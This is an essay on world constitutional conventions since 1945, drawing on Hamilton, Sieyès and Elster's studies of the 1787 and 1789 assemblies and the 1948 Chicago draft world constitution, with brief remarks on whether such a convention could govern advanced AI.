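# World constitutional conventions: attempts since 1945, and whether one could be given authority over advanced AI

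## What a world constituent assembly is, and who has wanted one

A constituent assembly writes or adopts a constitution, whereas a parliament makes ordinary laws under an existing one. A world constituent assembly would do this for a world government, whose constitution would bind people everywhere. Since 1945 several groups have drafted such a constitution or tried to gather such an assembly, mostly out of fear of another world war fought with atomic bombs, but none of their texts has governed anyone. The idea has returned in recent proposals to give a global convention authority over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the older attempts are the nearest thing to evidence about how that might go.

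### Treaties and constitutions

Suppose the world wants to ban a weapon. Under a treaty, governments promise one another not to build it. If one of them builds it anyway, the others can protest, cut off trade or go to war. Cutting off trade and going to war harm the whole country, including millions of people who had nothing to do with the weapon. Under a world constitution, a world legislature could make building the weapon a crime. The engineer who designed it and the minister who ordered it would then answer to a court, and nobody would need to punish their country.

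Alexander Hamilton made the classic version of this argument about the thirteen American states in number 15 of *The Federalist Papers* (1787). He was defending the proposed US Constitution against people who wanted to keep the Articles of Confederation, the looser agreement then in force. Under the Articles, Congress could ask the states for soldiers and money but could raise neither from individual citizens. Its resolutions were law in theory but "mere recommendations" in practice. Hamilton reasoned that a law needs a penalty, which only courts or armies can inflict. Courts can punish individuals, but enforcing a sentence against a state that refuses to comply takes an army. A union that legislates only for states therefore has to choose between war and doing nothing each time a state disobeys. America had mostly done nothing. The states that contributed least gave the others an excuse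 to contribute less, until Congress could barely maintain the appearance of a government.

Hamilton accepted that independent nations could sensibly form an alliance for a precise purpose and rely on good faith to carry it out. But he doubted that good faith would survive a strong immediate interest in breaking the agreement, and he cited the European alliances of the early eighteenth century, which the powers broke almost as soon as they formed them.

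Political writers call the kind of union Hamilton attacked a confederation. Its members remain sovereign, and its decisions apply only to governments. In a federation, member states keep their own governments and run most of their own affairs, but a central government makes laws for individuals on a limited list of subjects, so each person is a citizen of both their state and the federation. World federalism is the view that the world should have such a federation, with powers especially over war and arms. The historian Joseph Baratta, in *The Politics of World Federation*, counts the United Nations (UN) as a confederation, with the same flaw that Hamilton found in the Articles. He also insists that a federation is not a single world state that abolishes nations, and says he knows of no historical figure who advocated such a state.

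The contrast is less sharp than Hamilton made it. Some treaties now do reach individuals. The International Criminal Court, which governments created by a treaty that took effect in 2002, tries people for genocide and war crimes. And a world court trying to arrest the weapons engineer would have to get past the police and army of the country employing him. Even the American example is open to dispute. *The United World Federalists*, Jon Yoder's history of the main American group, cites the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr.'s objection that American unity owed less to the Constitution than to the Civil War. If a well-armed state shields the engineer, law over individuals turns back into war between governments. This is presumably why the federalists of the 1940s wanted national disarmament along with world law. But their scheme therefore depended on states giving up their weapons before anyone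 could make them do so.

### Who may make a constitution

A parliament gets its powers from a constitution, but the body that writes the constitution must get its powers from somewhere else. The usual account of their source comes from *What Is the Third Estate?* (1789), by the French churchman Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès. France was about to hold an Estates-General, an old form of assembly in which clergy, nobility and commoners sat as separate orders, and the orders were quarrelling over how to count their votes. Sieyès argued that only the nation can settle a dispute about the constitution, because any body sitting under the constitution gets its right to decide from the rules in dispute. He held that the nation exists before any constitution and has constituent power, the right of a people to make a constitution. Legislatures and executives have only constituted powers, which the constitution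 grants them, and they cannot change the terms of the grant.

A large nation cannot meet in one place, so it must send what Sieyès called "extraordinary representatives". They would sit for one purpose and a limited time, and no existing procedure would bind them. In his scheme, the 40,000 parishes of France would form groups of twenty or thirty, each group would elect deputies, and the provinces would send representatives on to the capital.

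Elster, Gargarella and colleagues point out in *Constituent Assemblies* that this is the source of a long tradition that treats unrestricted power as the mark of a constituent assembly, though they also describe real assemblies that had much less power. By their own test, an assembly is genuine only if those who set it up, or some of its members, want a constitution that limits the government. The bodies that adopted Soviet-style constitutions fail this test. The world federalists easily pass it, since their whole aim was to limit governments, but no government had agreed to the limits.

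Sieyès could also take the existence of the French nation for granted. He put it at twenty-six million people and knew which parishes they lived in. But he pictured the nations of the world as individuals in a state of nature, with no common society above them. Applying his theory to the whole world therefore requires claiming that humanity is a people, or could become one by deciding to. The federalists made that claim, drawing on Thomas Jefferson. On their reading of the Declaration of Independence, sovereignty is the people's right to set up whatever government will best secure their safety, so a people that transfers some powers to a world government exercises its sovereignty and loses none of it. Baratta accepts this argument but concedes that the great difficulty is whether a world community exists that is ready to act on it.

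Yoder records the objection of one critic, Harold Bradley, that a federation first needs a sense of community, which Americans had after their revolution and the world after 1945 almost entirely lacked. Alan Cranston, a federalist leader and later a US senator, replied in 1950 that people set up governments because they have to live together and find it hard to do so peacefully. Cranston's reply is a good argument that a world government would be useful, but a weaker explanation of why a Russian or an American in 1950 would have obeyed one.

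That last doubt is about legitimacy, meaning a widely accepted right to decide. Legitimacy is distinct from capacity, the physical or technical means to enforce a decision. Hamilton's Congress had a fair amount of legitimacy but hardly any capacity, while an occupying army has capacity but hardly any legitimacy. A government needs far fewer police when people accept its right to rule. The political scientist John Spanier, whom Yoder also quotes, rejected world government because, without a global consensus, its laws would lack the legitimacy that obedience requires. But legitimacy does not create capacity by itself. A government with an army could still refuse to carry out the decisions of an honestly elected world assembly.

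### From the League of Nations to Montreux

Proposals to unite nations go back centuries, but most of the early ones were for leagues. Demand for a federation with law over individuals grew as the League of Nations, founded after the First World War to keep the peace, failed in the 1930s. Rosika Schwimmer, a Hungarian pacifist, and Lola Maverick Lloyd, a suffragist from Texas, were among the first to organise for a world government. In 1915 they had helped organise the Peace Ship, a voyage paid for by the carmaker Henry Ford in the hope of ending the war by mediation. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which both women helped to form, they initially supported the League of Nations but gave up on it in the early 1930s, when they saw that it could not hold back militarism. They founded the Campaign for World Government in 1937.

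In their founding statement, the short pamphlet *Chaos, War, Or A New World Order*, Lloyd and Schwimmer (1937) called for an "All-Inclusive, Non-Military, Democratic Federation of Nations". Lloyd, quoted in Women in Peace's *Lola Maverick Lloyd*, considered traditional diplomacy "an outworn method" and international law discredited. She thought science and technology had made some world unity possible for the first time, and that if her generation did not use them for that purpose, others would misuse them in a new and terrible war.

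Other federalists were less inclusive. Clarence Streit's book *Union Now*, which did more than any other to start a popular movement, called for a union of the Atlantic democracies alone, which other countries could join as they became democratic. A group calling itself World Federalists started in New York in 1941. The movement therefore had a doctrine and some organisation before August 1945, but it gained a public only after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Yoder treats the bomb as the driving force, because it let federalists argue that there was no longer any other choice. In a 1946 Gallup poll, 52 per cent of Americans favoured their country's joining in the abolition of national armed forces, with an international police force to keep the peace, and 24 per cent opposed it. In a 1948 Roper poll, 63 per cent supported turning the UN into a strong federation. This support is striking,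 but the polls cover only one country, and respondents could favour abolishing armies without having to live with the consequences.

In February 1947 five American groups met in North Carolina and merged into the United World Federalists. The groups were Americans United for World Government, World Federalists, Student Federalists, the Massachusetts Committee for World Federation and World Citizens of Georgia. The new organization wanted a world government "With Limited Powers Adequate To Prevent War", a phrase included in its full name. It began with about 18,000 members and had about 45,000 two years later.

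The international movement took shape that August at Montreux in Switzerland. Over 400 people from more than twenty countries attended, according to Democracy Without Borders' *The Montreux Declaration for federal world government revisited* (2022). Max Habicht, the Swiss lawyer who opened the congress, described a world parliament deciding by majority vote, a world judiciary, and an executive whose police could "compel every human being", in any country, to obey the parliament's laws. The delegates included the same principle of enforcing world law on individuals in their joint statement, the World Federalist Movement's *Montreux Declaration* (1947). They also called for membership open to all nations, direct taxation, supranational armed forces, and national disarmament to the level needed for internal policing. They wanted the world government to own and control atomic development and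 "other scientific discoveries capable of mass destruction".

Federalists disagreed about open membership, and they still do. The delegates wanted the Soviet Union in, since a federation without it would not have prevented the war they feared. Looking back after 75 years, Democracy Without Borders calls it a delusion to have expected a true federation that included Stalin's government. Both points seem right, so the federation most likely to work would have excluded one of the two powers that most needed restraining.

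### Three routes

The Montreux delegates agreed more easily on the goal than on how to reach it, so they adopted two methods. They would mobilise the public to press governments to amend the UN Charter, and they would unofficially prepare a world constituent assembly to meet "not later than 1950". *Union for World Government*, a short item in a New Zealand newspaper that October, reports that the two Wellington delegates told their branch that future conferences would work towards that date. Meanwhile, some American scholars had begun another approach, writing the constitution first.

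The scholars were a committee at the University of Chicago, led by its chancellor, Robert Hutchins, and the professor of literature Giuseppe Antonio Borgese. They published a full draft in 1948. They had no mandate and did not claim one. Borgese called their text a myth, in the sense of a "proposal to history". Baratta explains that he meant something that expresses the hopes of its age and moves people to act. The argument for starting with a draft is that nobody can seriously support or oppose a world government until they know what powers it would have and who would choose its members.

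A second group wanted the peoples of the world to elect an assembly without going through their governments. Its leader was Henry Usborne, a British member of parliament, and its supporters included Schwimmer, her colleague Edith Wynner and Lloyd's daughter Georgia. They argued that national governments naturally oppose any plan to reduce national sovereignty, so it makes no sense to wait for them to propose one. Elected delegates would also have a right to draft a constitution that no committee of professors could claim. This is almost the same as Sieyès's theory, including its use of parishes, except that Usborne's side hoped to use the states' own electoral machinery where it could. The attempt to hold such an assembly at Geneva in December 1950 achieved very little. Baratta reports that most supporters of a peoples' convention saw it mainly as a way to educate the public and frighten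 officials into reforming the UN.

Most of the movement, including the United World Federalists, preferred to go through governments from the start. Article 109 of the UN Charter provides for a general conference to review the Charter, and the federalists hoped to use such a conference to turn the UN into a federation. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn later worked out the most detailed plan of this kind. According to World Federalist Movement – Canada's *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, they believed that states would accept even very large changes if shown a practical way to peace, since they shared an interest in it. The advantage of this route is that any resulting changes would be law, and most of the governments bound by them would have consented. But under the same article, any one of the Security Council's five permanent members can block a change by refusing to ratify it.

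The routes were less separate than their supporters sometimes claimed. The Montreux delegates wanted governments and parliaments, as well as "the peoples themselves", to ratify their assembly's constitution. An assembly elected independently of governments would therefore still have needed their approval.

A world assembly would need some way to make its decisions binding on those who already hold power. In 1947 those were above all the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union, which was working on them. A federalist drawing up the Montreux list of dangerous discoveries today would probably add advanced AI, where companies hold power as well as states. An assembly that wanted authority over AI would need those companies and states to comply even when they disagreed with its decisions, and to keep complying as their systems grew more capable.

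## What limits a constituent assembly: Philadelphia 1787 and Paris 1789

National constituent assemblies have met the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Someone already holds power when the delegates arrive, and has usually invited them. By the mid-1990s the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster had found many studies of particular constitutions and their effects, but no general account of how people come to write them. His *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995) sketched one, drawing mostly on two assemblies. The Federal Convention met at Philadelphia in 1787 and wrote the US Constitution, which is still in force. The French Constituent Assembly sat from 1789 to 1791, first at Versailles and then in Paris, and its constitution collapsed within a year. Elster left out Asia, Africa and Latin America because he felt he knew too little about them, so his account is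 a theory of Western constitution-making.

### Limits before and after

An upstream constraint is a limit set on an assembly before it starts work. It usually comes from one of two actors, the one that decides the assembly will meet or the one that chooses the delegates. Either may attach instructions about procedure or about what the constitution must contain. A downstream constraint comes from whoever must approve the finished text or carry it out. It affects the drafting long before any ratification vote, because delegates have a reason to leave out anything they know the ratifiers will reject.

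Elster admits that the distinction between upstream and downstream constraints is not sharp. Whoever convenes the assembly normally also sets the rule for ratification, so a downstream constraint often starts as an upstream instruction. The larger problem is that "a constraint that can be ignored is no constraint", and delegates can disobey.

### Philadelphia

Congress called the Philadelphia Convention and limited it to proposing changes to the Articles of Confederation. Under the Articles, all thirteen state legislatures had to approve any change. The legislatures also picked the delegates, except in South Carolina, where the legislature left the choice to the governor. Delaware's legislature forbade its delegates to give up the rule that each state had one vote. The delegates had asked for this instruction themselves, presumably because negotiators who cannot give way are harder to pressure.

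The convention followed Delaware's instruction in part and Congress's hardly at all. It wrote an entirely new constitution, sought approval from specially elected state conventions instead of the legislatures, and declared that nine states could bring it into force among themselves. *Introducing Constituent Assemblies*, the opening chapter of the volume Elster edited with Gargarella and others, treats bypassing the legislatures as the especially important act of disobedience. The new constitution would take power from the state legislatures, which would hardly have agreed to it. The unanimity rule was nearly as dangerous to ratification, since it gave every state a veto, including Rhode Island, which had refused to send anyone to Philadelphia.

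This replaced an impossible downstream constraint with one the delegates thought they could meet. They still had to win over nine states, and this shaped the text, sometimes for the worse. Some delegates from states without slavery defended the slaveholders' interests because they feared that too few states would ratify a constitution hostile to slavery. Delaware's instruction was arguably decisive in making the large states accept equal representation in the Senate, according to the same chapter.

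To get its draft to the voters, the convention also relied on the cooperation of the bodies whose instructions it had broken. Congress forwarded the draft to the states, and the state legislatures organised the elections to the ratifying conventions, even though the draft no longer required the legislatures' consent.

### Paris

Louis XVI summoned the Estates-General because his government had run out of money. He decided that the commoners, the Third Estate, would have as many deputies as the clergy and nobility combined, but the effect of this concession depended on how the deputies would vote. If each estate cast one vote, the clergy and nobility would win two to one, whereas if the deputies voted individually, the Third Estate would need only a few defectors from the other estates. Many deputies also carried binding mandates from the people who had elected them. Common mandates required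 deputies to insist on voting by estate and to give the king an absolute veto over laws.

The Third Estate refused to sit as a separate order. In June 1789 it declared itself the National Assembly, and within ten days the king had told the other two orders to join it. From then on deputies voted by head. Sieyès argued that deputies bound by mandates could not do their job, which was to propose, listen and change their minds until they had formed a common will. Voters forming their opinions at home could not do this because they never heard one another's reasons. Louis XVI disallowed the mandates in June, when he still hoped to direct the proceedings, and the assembly rejected them in July. Elster credits the assembly, while *Introducing Constituent Assemblies* credits the king. Louis had convened the assembly and helped free its deputies from their voters' instructions, and they soon used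 that freedom against him.

The king's one remaining downstream constraint on the assembly was the right he claimed to veto the constitution itself. The deputies could be certain that he would use it unless the constitution gave him a veto over laws. Anticipating this should have led them to grant him that veto, but they gave him only a suspensive one, which could delay a law but not block it permanently.

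They could do so because the Paris crowds supported them. In the first days of July Louis had reinforced the troops around Versailles, which was understood as a threat. When the assembly asked him to withdraw them, he answered that they were there to control Paris, and offered to move the assembly to Noyon or Soissons, well away from the capital, if the deputies felt uneasy. The deputies could not accept, because the crowds were the only force they had to set against the king's. On 14 July a crowd took the Bastille, and the king agreed to send the troops away. He could still refuse to approve the constitution, but he could no longer expect his refusal to stop it.

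### Why assemblies disobey

Elster sums up the relation between the authority that creates a constituent assembly (the kingmaker) and the assembly itself (the king) in two rival slogans: "Let the kingmaker beware of the king" and "Let the king beware of the kingmaker". In Philadelphia and Paris the assembly won, and he thinks we should have expected it to. An old regime calls a constituent assembly because something in the regime has failed. Yet that regime also sets the assembly's terms, and the delegates can fairly ask why they should take orders from the regime they have come to replace. Two decades later his view had, if anything, hardened. Elster writes in *The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making* that conveners and selectors may try to impose their preferences but "rarely succeed".

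This explains why delegates feel entitled to disobey, but not why they get away with it. His third case helps explain that. In 1948 the Western Allies told the West Germans to write a constitution, leave most powers with the states and have the voters ratify it in a referendum. Although the Allies were not a failed regime and had armies in the country, the Germans got them to accept ratification by state legislatures instead. They argued that a referendum campaign would help Communist propaganda, which was persuasive after the Communist takeover in Prague that February. They also exploited disagreements among the Allies and the British wish to stop paying for the occupation. But they resisted only some of the instructions about decentralisation.

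In all three cases the assembly had leverage over its creator. The American Congress had no means of coercing the convention and little to lose by letting it try. Louis had soldiers but could not count on them against Paris, and the Allies wanted a stable West Germany more than any particular clause. Where the creator's position is stronger, delegates tend to stay within the limits set for them. *Introducing Constituent Assemblies* mentions Argentina in 1994, where a law that followed a pact between government and opposition limited what the assembly could change.

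### Interest, passion and reason

Delegates' own motives also limit them. Elster borrows three kinds of motive from the French moralists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Interest is the pursuit of advantage for oneself, one's group or one's institution rather than the whole community. Passion covers emotions such as fear, anger, enthusiasm and vanity, and in the 1995 article it also includes lasting prejudices. Reason is an impartial concern for the public good and for individual rights.

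Personal interest mattered less at Philadelphia than the convention's critics have claimed. Some delegates who held government debt argued for clauses that would pay them, but a substantial number voted against their own financial interests. Group interests mattered far more. The Constitution contains one bargain between slave states and trading states and another between small and large states. In Paris, the first major dispute was over which estates would be able to outvote the others.

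The night of 4 August 1789 is his best example of passion. Peasants were looting castles, burning the records of feudal dues and in some places killing nobles. The deputies first resolved to crush the rising, and a day later they virtually abolished feudalism. They acted at first out of fear, then out of enthusiasm and spite. When the bishop of Chartres proposed ending the nobles' exclusive hunting rights, the Duc du Châtelet told his neighbours that he would take the bishop's tithe in return, and moved to abolish it. A week earlier the assembly had adopted a rule requiring three separate days of discussion for constitutional proposals, to prevent decisions of this kind, but it ignored the rule. An assembly with no authority above it can waive any procedure it has set for itself, and it is most likely to do so in the moods the procedure was meant to guard against.

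Delegates were sometimes guided by reason as well. James Madison of Virginia favoured direct election of the president even though it would weaken the South, whose slaves could not vote. In May 1791 the French deputies unanimously barred themselves from sitting in the first ordinary legislature, so that nobody could accuse them of designing it for their own benefit. Their motives were at least partly admirable, though Elster suspects that many of them were afraid of seeming selfish. The ban was a disaster because it filled the new legislature with inexperienced men, whom the Jacobin political clubs easily dominated.

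In 1995 he treated passion mainly as a danger, but he has since come to think that assemblies cannot do without it. He argues, roughly, that people write new constitutions in crises, which bring strong emotions, and these lead to wishful thinking and haste. But a major reform always hurts some well-organised interest, and defeating one takes passion because calm reasoning is rarely enough. In his view, passion therefore makes a new constitution possible but also tends to damage the process of writing it and, to a lesser extent, the constitution itself.

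His favourite illustration is Norway in 1814. The great powers had just transferred the country from Denmark to Sweden, and a sober observer would have seen no chance of independence. Enthusiastic delegates still wrote a liberal constitution for an independent Norway. Norway lost its independence within months but kept nearly everything else in the text, far more than the delegates could have negotiated by being realistic.

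Elster knows of one good counterexample, Sweden's calm reform of 1974, but there may be more. In *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009) studied a much larger set of constitutions and concluded that crises often come first, but that scholars have probably underestimated how many constitutions are written without one. But many of those crisis-free constitutions came from new leaders in socialist states who had no organised opposition to overcome, so they do little to refute the claim that passion is necessary where such opposition exists.

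### Arguing, bargaining and threats

Elster (2005), in *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation*, distinguishes two ways people try to reach agreement. They can argue, which means trying to persuade one another with reasons, or bargain, which means exchanging threats and promises. Constituent assemblies do both, and it is often hard to tell them apart because delegates usually present selfish aims as principles. For example, a large party that wants majority voting because it will win more seats that way speaks of the country's need for stable government, while a small party that wants proportional representation for the same reason speaks of fairness to all voters.

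Elster argues that the principles delegates invoke are more than decoration, because nobody would gain anything by appealing to the public interest if nobody ever cared about it. Invoking a principle also constrains delegates who do so insincerely. A delegate who has relied on a principle once has to stick to it when it becomes inconvenient, and a principle that fits the speaker's interest too perfectly convinces no one. To sound impartial, framers who wanted to keep the vote for the wealthy have therefore proposed literacy tests instead of property tests, even though literacy tests let in some of the literate poor and shut out some of the illiterate rich.

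Members of a constituent assembly can trade votes, each supporting a clause the other wants. Such promises are weaker than in a parliament, because the members will soon disperse and have little reason to fear retaliation if they break their word. At Philadelphia, the large states accepted equal votes in the Senate in return for barring it from proposing or amending money bills. The convention later restored the Senate's power to amend them.

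More serious bargaining depends on forces outside the hall. On 30 June 1787 Gunning Bedford of Delaware told the large states that if they dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find "some foreign ally of more honor and good faith". Five days later Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania answered that the country had to unite, and that "if persuasion does not unite it, the sword will". He also mentioned the gallows. Both sides then backed down by redescribing their threats as warnings. A warning, in Elster's usage, differs from a threat in that it describes something that will happen whatever the speaker wants, rather than something the speaker will do. Delegates can therefore use a warning to frighten their opponents while still appearing to reason with them.

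Some statements are partly warnings and partly threats. Mirabeau, the most famous orator in the French assembly, said in public that the king's soldiers might forget they were soldiers and remember that they were men. He phrased this as a warning, but soldiers would hear of it, and that may have made them more likely to act as he described.

### Closed doors and open galleries

The Philadelphia delegates met in secret. Madison later explained that men who had taken a position in public would have felt obliged to keep it, while in private they could yield to a better argument. Delegates did change their minds, but secrecy also let them press their interests without presenting them as principles. Madison's notes record very hard bargaining alongside exceptionally good discussion.

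The French assembly had about 1,200 members, noisy public galleries and newspapers ready to print the speeches. Most deputies read from prepared texts. Gouverneur Morris, then in Paris, complained that the two sides' arguments almost never addressed each other. Elster writes in *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making* that he has not come across a single deputy who openly changed his opinion in more than twenty thousand pages of records. Radical deputies demanded roll-call votes so that spectators could list their opponents' names and circulate them in Paris. Fear of those lists contributed a good deal to the defeat of a second chamber and of the absolute royal veto.

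The two assemblies differed in more than publicity. Philadelphia had 55 delegates, few enough to hold a conversation, while Paris had 1,200, too many to do so even in private. The French deputies also had an armed crowd nearby, and the Americans did not. Elster's broader claim, that secrecy improves discussion but encourages deals while publicity does roughly the reverse, is plausible on general grounds, but these two cases illustrate it without providing much evidence for it.

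### How Elster would design an assembly

His recommendations follow from these mechanisms, though he offers several tentatively. Committees should meet in private and the full assembly in public, as happened in Spain in 1978. Voters should elect delegates by proportional representation, since the assembly ought to be broadly representative even if later parliaments are not. The assembly should have a single chamber, a deadline so that nobody can win by stalling, and a meeting place far from the capital and from any troops. Experts should have a small role, because lawyers dislike the vague wording that agreement sometimes needs. If possible, the constitution should take effect only after some years, so that the delegates writing it cannot tell which clauses will benefit them.

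*The Optimal Design of a Constitution-making Process* (Elster 2008) compares constitution-making to an hourglass, with wide public debate before the assembly meets, a narrow middle in which a fairly small body deliberates, and then public debate and a referendum.

His firmest advice is that a constituent assembly should not also serve as the ordinary legislature, and that legislatures should not have a central place in ratification. He argues that people who expect to sit in parliament will write a constitution that makes parliament too strong, as happened in Poland in 1921 and France in 1946. He also argues that an assembly that has to govern will not have time to think. The French deputies of 1789 repeatedly interrupted their work on the constitution to deal with emergencies, while the Philadelphia delegates worked on nothing else.

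A study of 411 national constitutions does not support the first argument. Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount sorted the constitutions by who had written them and scored each from 0 to 1 according to how many of twenty-one powers it gave the legislature. If Elster were right, constitutions written by legislatures would have scored highest. Those written by special assemblies scored slightly higher, though the difference was not significant. Only constitutions written mainly by presidents, monarchs or other executives gave legislatures significantly less power.

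Elster replied in a footnote that the data were suspect because they included thirty-three constitutions of the Dominican Republic, four of them enacted by the dictator Rafael Trujillo. His objection depends on distinguishing genuine assemblies from shams that never meant to restrain the government. *Introducing Constituent Assemblies* quotes a remark, sometimes credited to Napoleon, that a constitution should be short and obscure so that it does not hinder the government. An assembly that writes a constitution with that aim is not evidence of how genuine framers behave.

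That is a fair objection to counting Trujillo, but the theory might still fail with the shams excluded. The political scientist Gabriel Negretto, who studied only Latin American presidential systems, also found that whether a special or a mixed assembly wrote the constitution made no difference to the balance of powers. The argument from lack of time does not depend on these results, and it now seems the better reason for keeping the two jobs apart.

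Much of this advice assumes calm and leisure, which constitution-makers seldom have. Elster concludes that people should write a constitution in undisturbed conditions because it should last for generations, but that they rarely start until a crisis forces them to, and a crisis brings fear, haste and threats. Without a crisis, talks drift. In the early 1990s, when failure would not bring disaster, Canadian leaders twice tried and failed to agree on a new constitutional settlement.

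### When nobody stands above the assembly

A world constituent assembly would have no Congress or king above it, so it could be seen as freer than any assembly before it. Sieyès had to assert the freedom of the constituent power against a monarch with an army and a legal claim to rule, whereas no institution claims to govern the whole world. The assembly would have no mandate limiting it and no existing legislature protecting its own powers, and it could choose its own rule for ratification, as the Philadelphia delegates did.

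The other reading is that it would have no source of authority. Elster observes that constituent assemblies are "rarely self-created", and the authorities that tried to constrain the assemblies of 1787 and 1789 had also given them most of their authority. Louis's summons led to the elections across France that gave Sieyès and Mirabeau their seats. The American legislatures appointed the delegates and later arranged the vote on their work. If the same fifty-five men had met in Philadelphia on their own initiative, they might have written the same document, but it would have had no official standing.

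The assembly would face downstream constraints even without a formal ratifier. In *Constitution Makers on Constitution Making*, Ginsburg and Bisarya update Elster's scheme with seven recent cases and agree with him that no assembly is truly unconstrained. Kosovo's elected assembly formally adopted the constitution, but they judge that this step was insignificant compared with the need for international approval. The real ratifier is whoever can stop the text from taking effect, whether or not the rules mention them. For a world constitution, that would include any government strong enough to ignore it.

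Threats to leave would also work differently in a world assembly. When Bedford spoke of leaving at Philadelphia, Morris could answer that trade, kinship and if necessary the sword would hold the small states in. A world assembly could not answer a great power this way, because forcing it back would mean the war that the constitution was supposed to prevent. The states that least need a world government would therefore have the most say over its terms.

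The second reading seems to me the stronger one, because the freedom in the first is only freedom to write.

The Paris deputies overcame a hostile king because a crowd supporting them could make refusing more dangerous for him than consenting. A world assembly would need similar public pressure inside each of the powerful states. In 1947 that would have meant pressure in both Washington and Moscow, and Soviet citizens had no safe way to apply it.

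## The Chicago draft of 1948

The Committee to Frame a World Constitution met from November 1945 to July 1947 at the University of Chicago and in New York. No government had convened it or was waiting to ratify its text, so it worked without the constraints that conveners and ratifiers placed on the delegates at Philadelphia and Paris. Its thirteen members needed only to agree with one another, but two refused to sign.

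### A committee of professors

Physicists at the University of Chicago started the first nuclear reactor at the university's football ground in December 1942, as a step towards the atomic bomb. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the head of the university, Robert Hutchins, called on the radio for world institutions stronger than the UN. René Wadlow, in a short biography of Hutchins for the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, notes that the people who wrote the UN Charter did not know what atomic energy could do.

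Five weeks later two humanities professors, Giuseppe Antonio Borgese and Richard McKeon, wrote to Hutchins proposing a constitution that both the Americans and the Russians could accept. Hutchins approved at once and found university money for the project. This account comes from *Philosophy in Action* (2009), an undergraduate thesis for which Alberto Bravo read over 4,000 pages of the committee's transcripts and records. Bravo, whose own teacher had studied under McKeon, takes McKeon's side in most of what follows.

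Hutchins became president of the committee, McKeon its chairman and Borgese its secretary. Borgese had left Italy in 1931 after refusing to swear the Fascist oath. The other members included Mortimer Adler, who taught the philosophy of law, and Rexford Tugwell, a New Deal official who had just finished governing Puerto Rico. Two law deans, Wilber Katz of Chicago and James Landis, formerly of Harvard, also served, as did Charles McIlwain, a Harvard historian of constitutions. The remaining members were the anthropologist Robert Redfield, the Canadian political economist Harold Innis, Albert Guérard of Stanford, Erich Kahler of the New School and Stringfellow Barr of St John's College. Three more men joined at the start but soon withdrew, including the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, who later became the best-known critic of the idea of a world constitution.

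All the members were men, and all but Innis worked in the United States. A few had come from Europe, but none came from the Soviet Union, whose agreement was a main aim of the project, or from China, India, Africa or Latin America. The *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) reflects this membership. It distinguishes the citizen from the "ward and pupil of the World Commonwealth", and gives the world government charge of territories "still immature for self-government" until that government declares them ready. A member from one of those territories would probably have objected.

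### Five drafts and McKeon's refusal

The committee meant to settle its principles before drafting. In December 1945 Adler and McKeon presented a report that sorted the possibilities into alliances, leagues, federal unions and unitary states. Federal unions and unitary states both take their central authority from the people, but in a unitary state local governments exist only by permission of the central government, which can change or abolish them. The members unanimously favoured a federal government. In a second report, Landis asked how little authority such a government would need.

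Borgese then presented a complete constitution of forty-one articles, which he had written alone over the previous three months. He said he hoped it would stimulate discussion. It started an argument about whether to write an ideal constitution or one the world was ready to accept, and the members adjourned in deadlock. By the following May, Adler, Guérard, McKeon and Tugwell had each written a draft or a sketch too, so the committee, which had begun with two camps, now had five positions.

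In January 1947 Borgese and Adler combined their ideas in a compromise called Constitution 113, and the committee stopped considering alternatives despite McKeon's objections. At its thirteenth conference that July, it approved a second revision, Constitution 144, which it published as the Preliminary Draft. Bravo traces the final text through all its versions to the one Borgese brought in December 1945, which he had spent three months writing without being asked. Any assembly could be steered in the same way if one member arrives with a finished text and the others have only questions.

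McKeon had stayed away from the last conference, and in August he told Borgese that he would not sign. He thought the President too strong and the division of the world into nine regions artificial. He denied that natural law existed, and saw no reason to put a disputed philosophical doctrine into a document that people of every philosophy had to accept. He also thought no prudent national leader would hand over all weapons at once, as the draft required. In his own version, he sought a compromise between a federation and a confederation. It would have begun with a truce and a short list of agreed purposes, and left governments to negotiate the rest. Borgese believed that peace depended on justice, so he wanted to state the principles of justice at the start. He answered McKeon's letter by formally excluding him from the committee. Landis did not sign either.

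The majority had a serious argument for its more ambitious plan. In *The Making of World Government*, a radio discussion broadcast in November 1946, Adler, Borgese and Tugwell (1946) rejected the idea of a world government that would only prevent war. Borgese pointed out that fear of the atomic bomb was largely "an American monopoly". Ordinary armies and bombers could destroy most other countries, so those countries had little to gain from a government that controlled only the newest weapons. To them, the American proposal would look like a request for insurance "without any premiums to pay". Tugwell added that the larger programme might even be easier to get, since it offered people what they most wanted.

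The draft accordingly gives the world government wide responsibilities, including levying taxes, issuing money, regulating commerce, approving immigration laws and helping poor states pay for schools and social security. It would also buy out any business that had become a transnational monopoly, at a price fixed by law. Poor countries had a reason to join a government with these powers, but rich ones, including the United States, the richest of all, had a reason to refuse. Adler had opened the broadcast with the news that Massachusetts voters had just backed world government by nine to one, but they had not been voting on this version of it.

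McKeon had the better sense of what governments might sign, though none had offered to sign his version either.

### From population to regions

The people would directly elect only one body, the Federal Convention. Each state would have one delegate per million inhabitants, with a remainder above half a million counting as another million. A state with between 100,000 and a million people would still get one delegate, and a smaller state would vote with its nearest neighbour. The Convention would meet for thirty days every third May, mainly to elect the other officials.

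For this purpose it would split into nine Electoral Colleges, one for each region of "kindred nations and cultures". The draft gives most of the regions invented names, such as Atlantis for the United States and its associates and Asia Major for China, Japan and Korea. Some countries could choose their region. Britain could join Europe or the United States, and Pakistan could choose from three regions.

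The legislature, called the Council, would have ninety-nine members. Each region would supply nine, regardless of its population, for a total of eighty-one. The Convention would choose the other eighteen, who could come from anywhere, from candidates nominated by organisations active in more than three regions. The following table shows how this allocation affects five of the regions. It uses rounded population estimates, counts one delegate per million and leaves out optional members such as Britain and Pakistan.

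| Region | Convention delegates, 1948 | Convention delegates, today | Regional seats in the Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Japan and Korea | 650 | 1,640 | 9 |
| India | 350 | 1,470 | 9 |
| Africa south of the Sahara | 175 | 1,300 | 9 |
| Soviet Union (today Russia alone) | 175 | 144 | 9 |
| United States | 147 | 345 | 9 |
| All nine regions | 2,400 | 8,300 | 81 |

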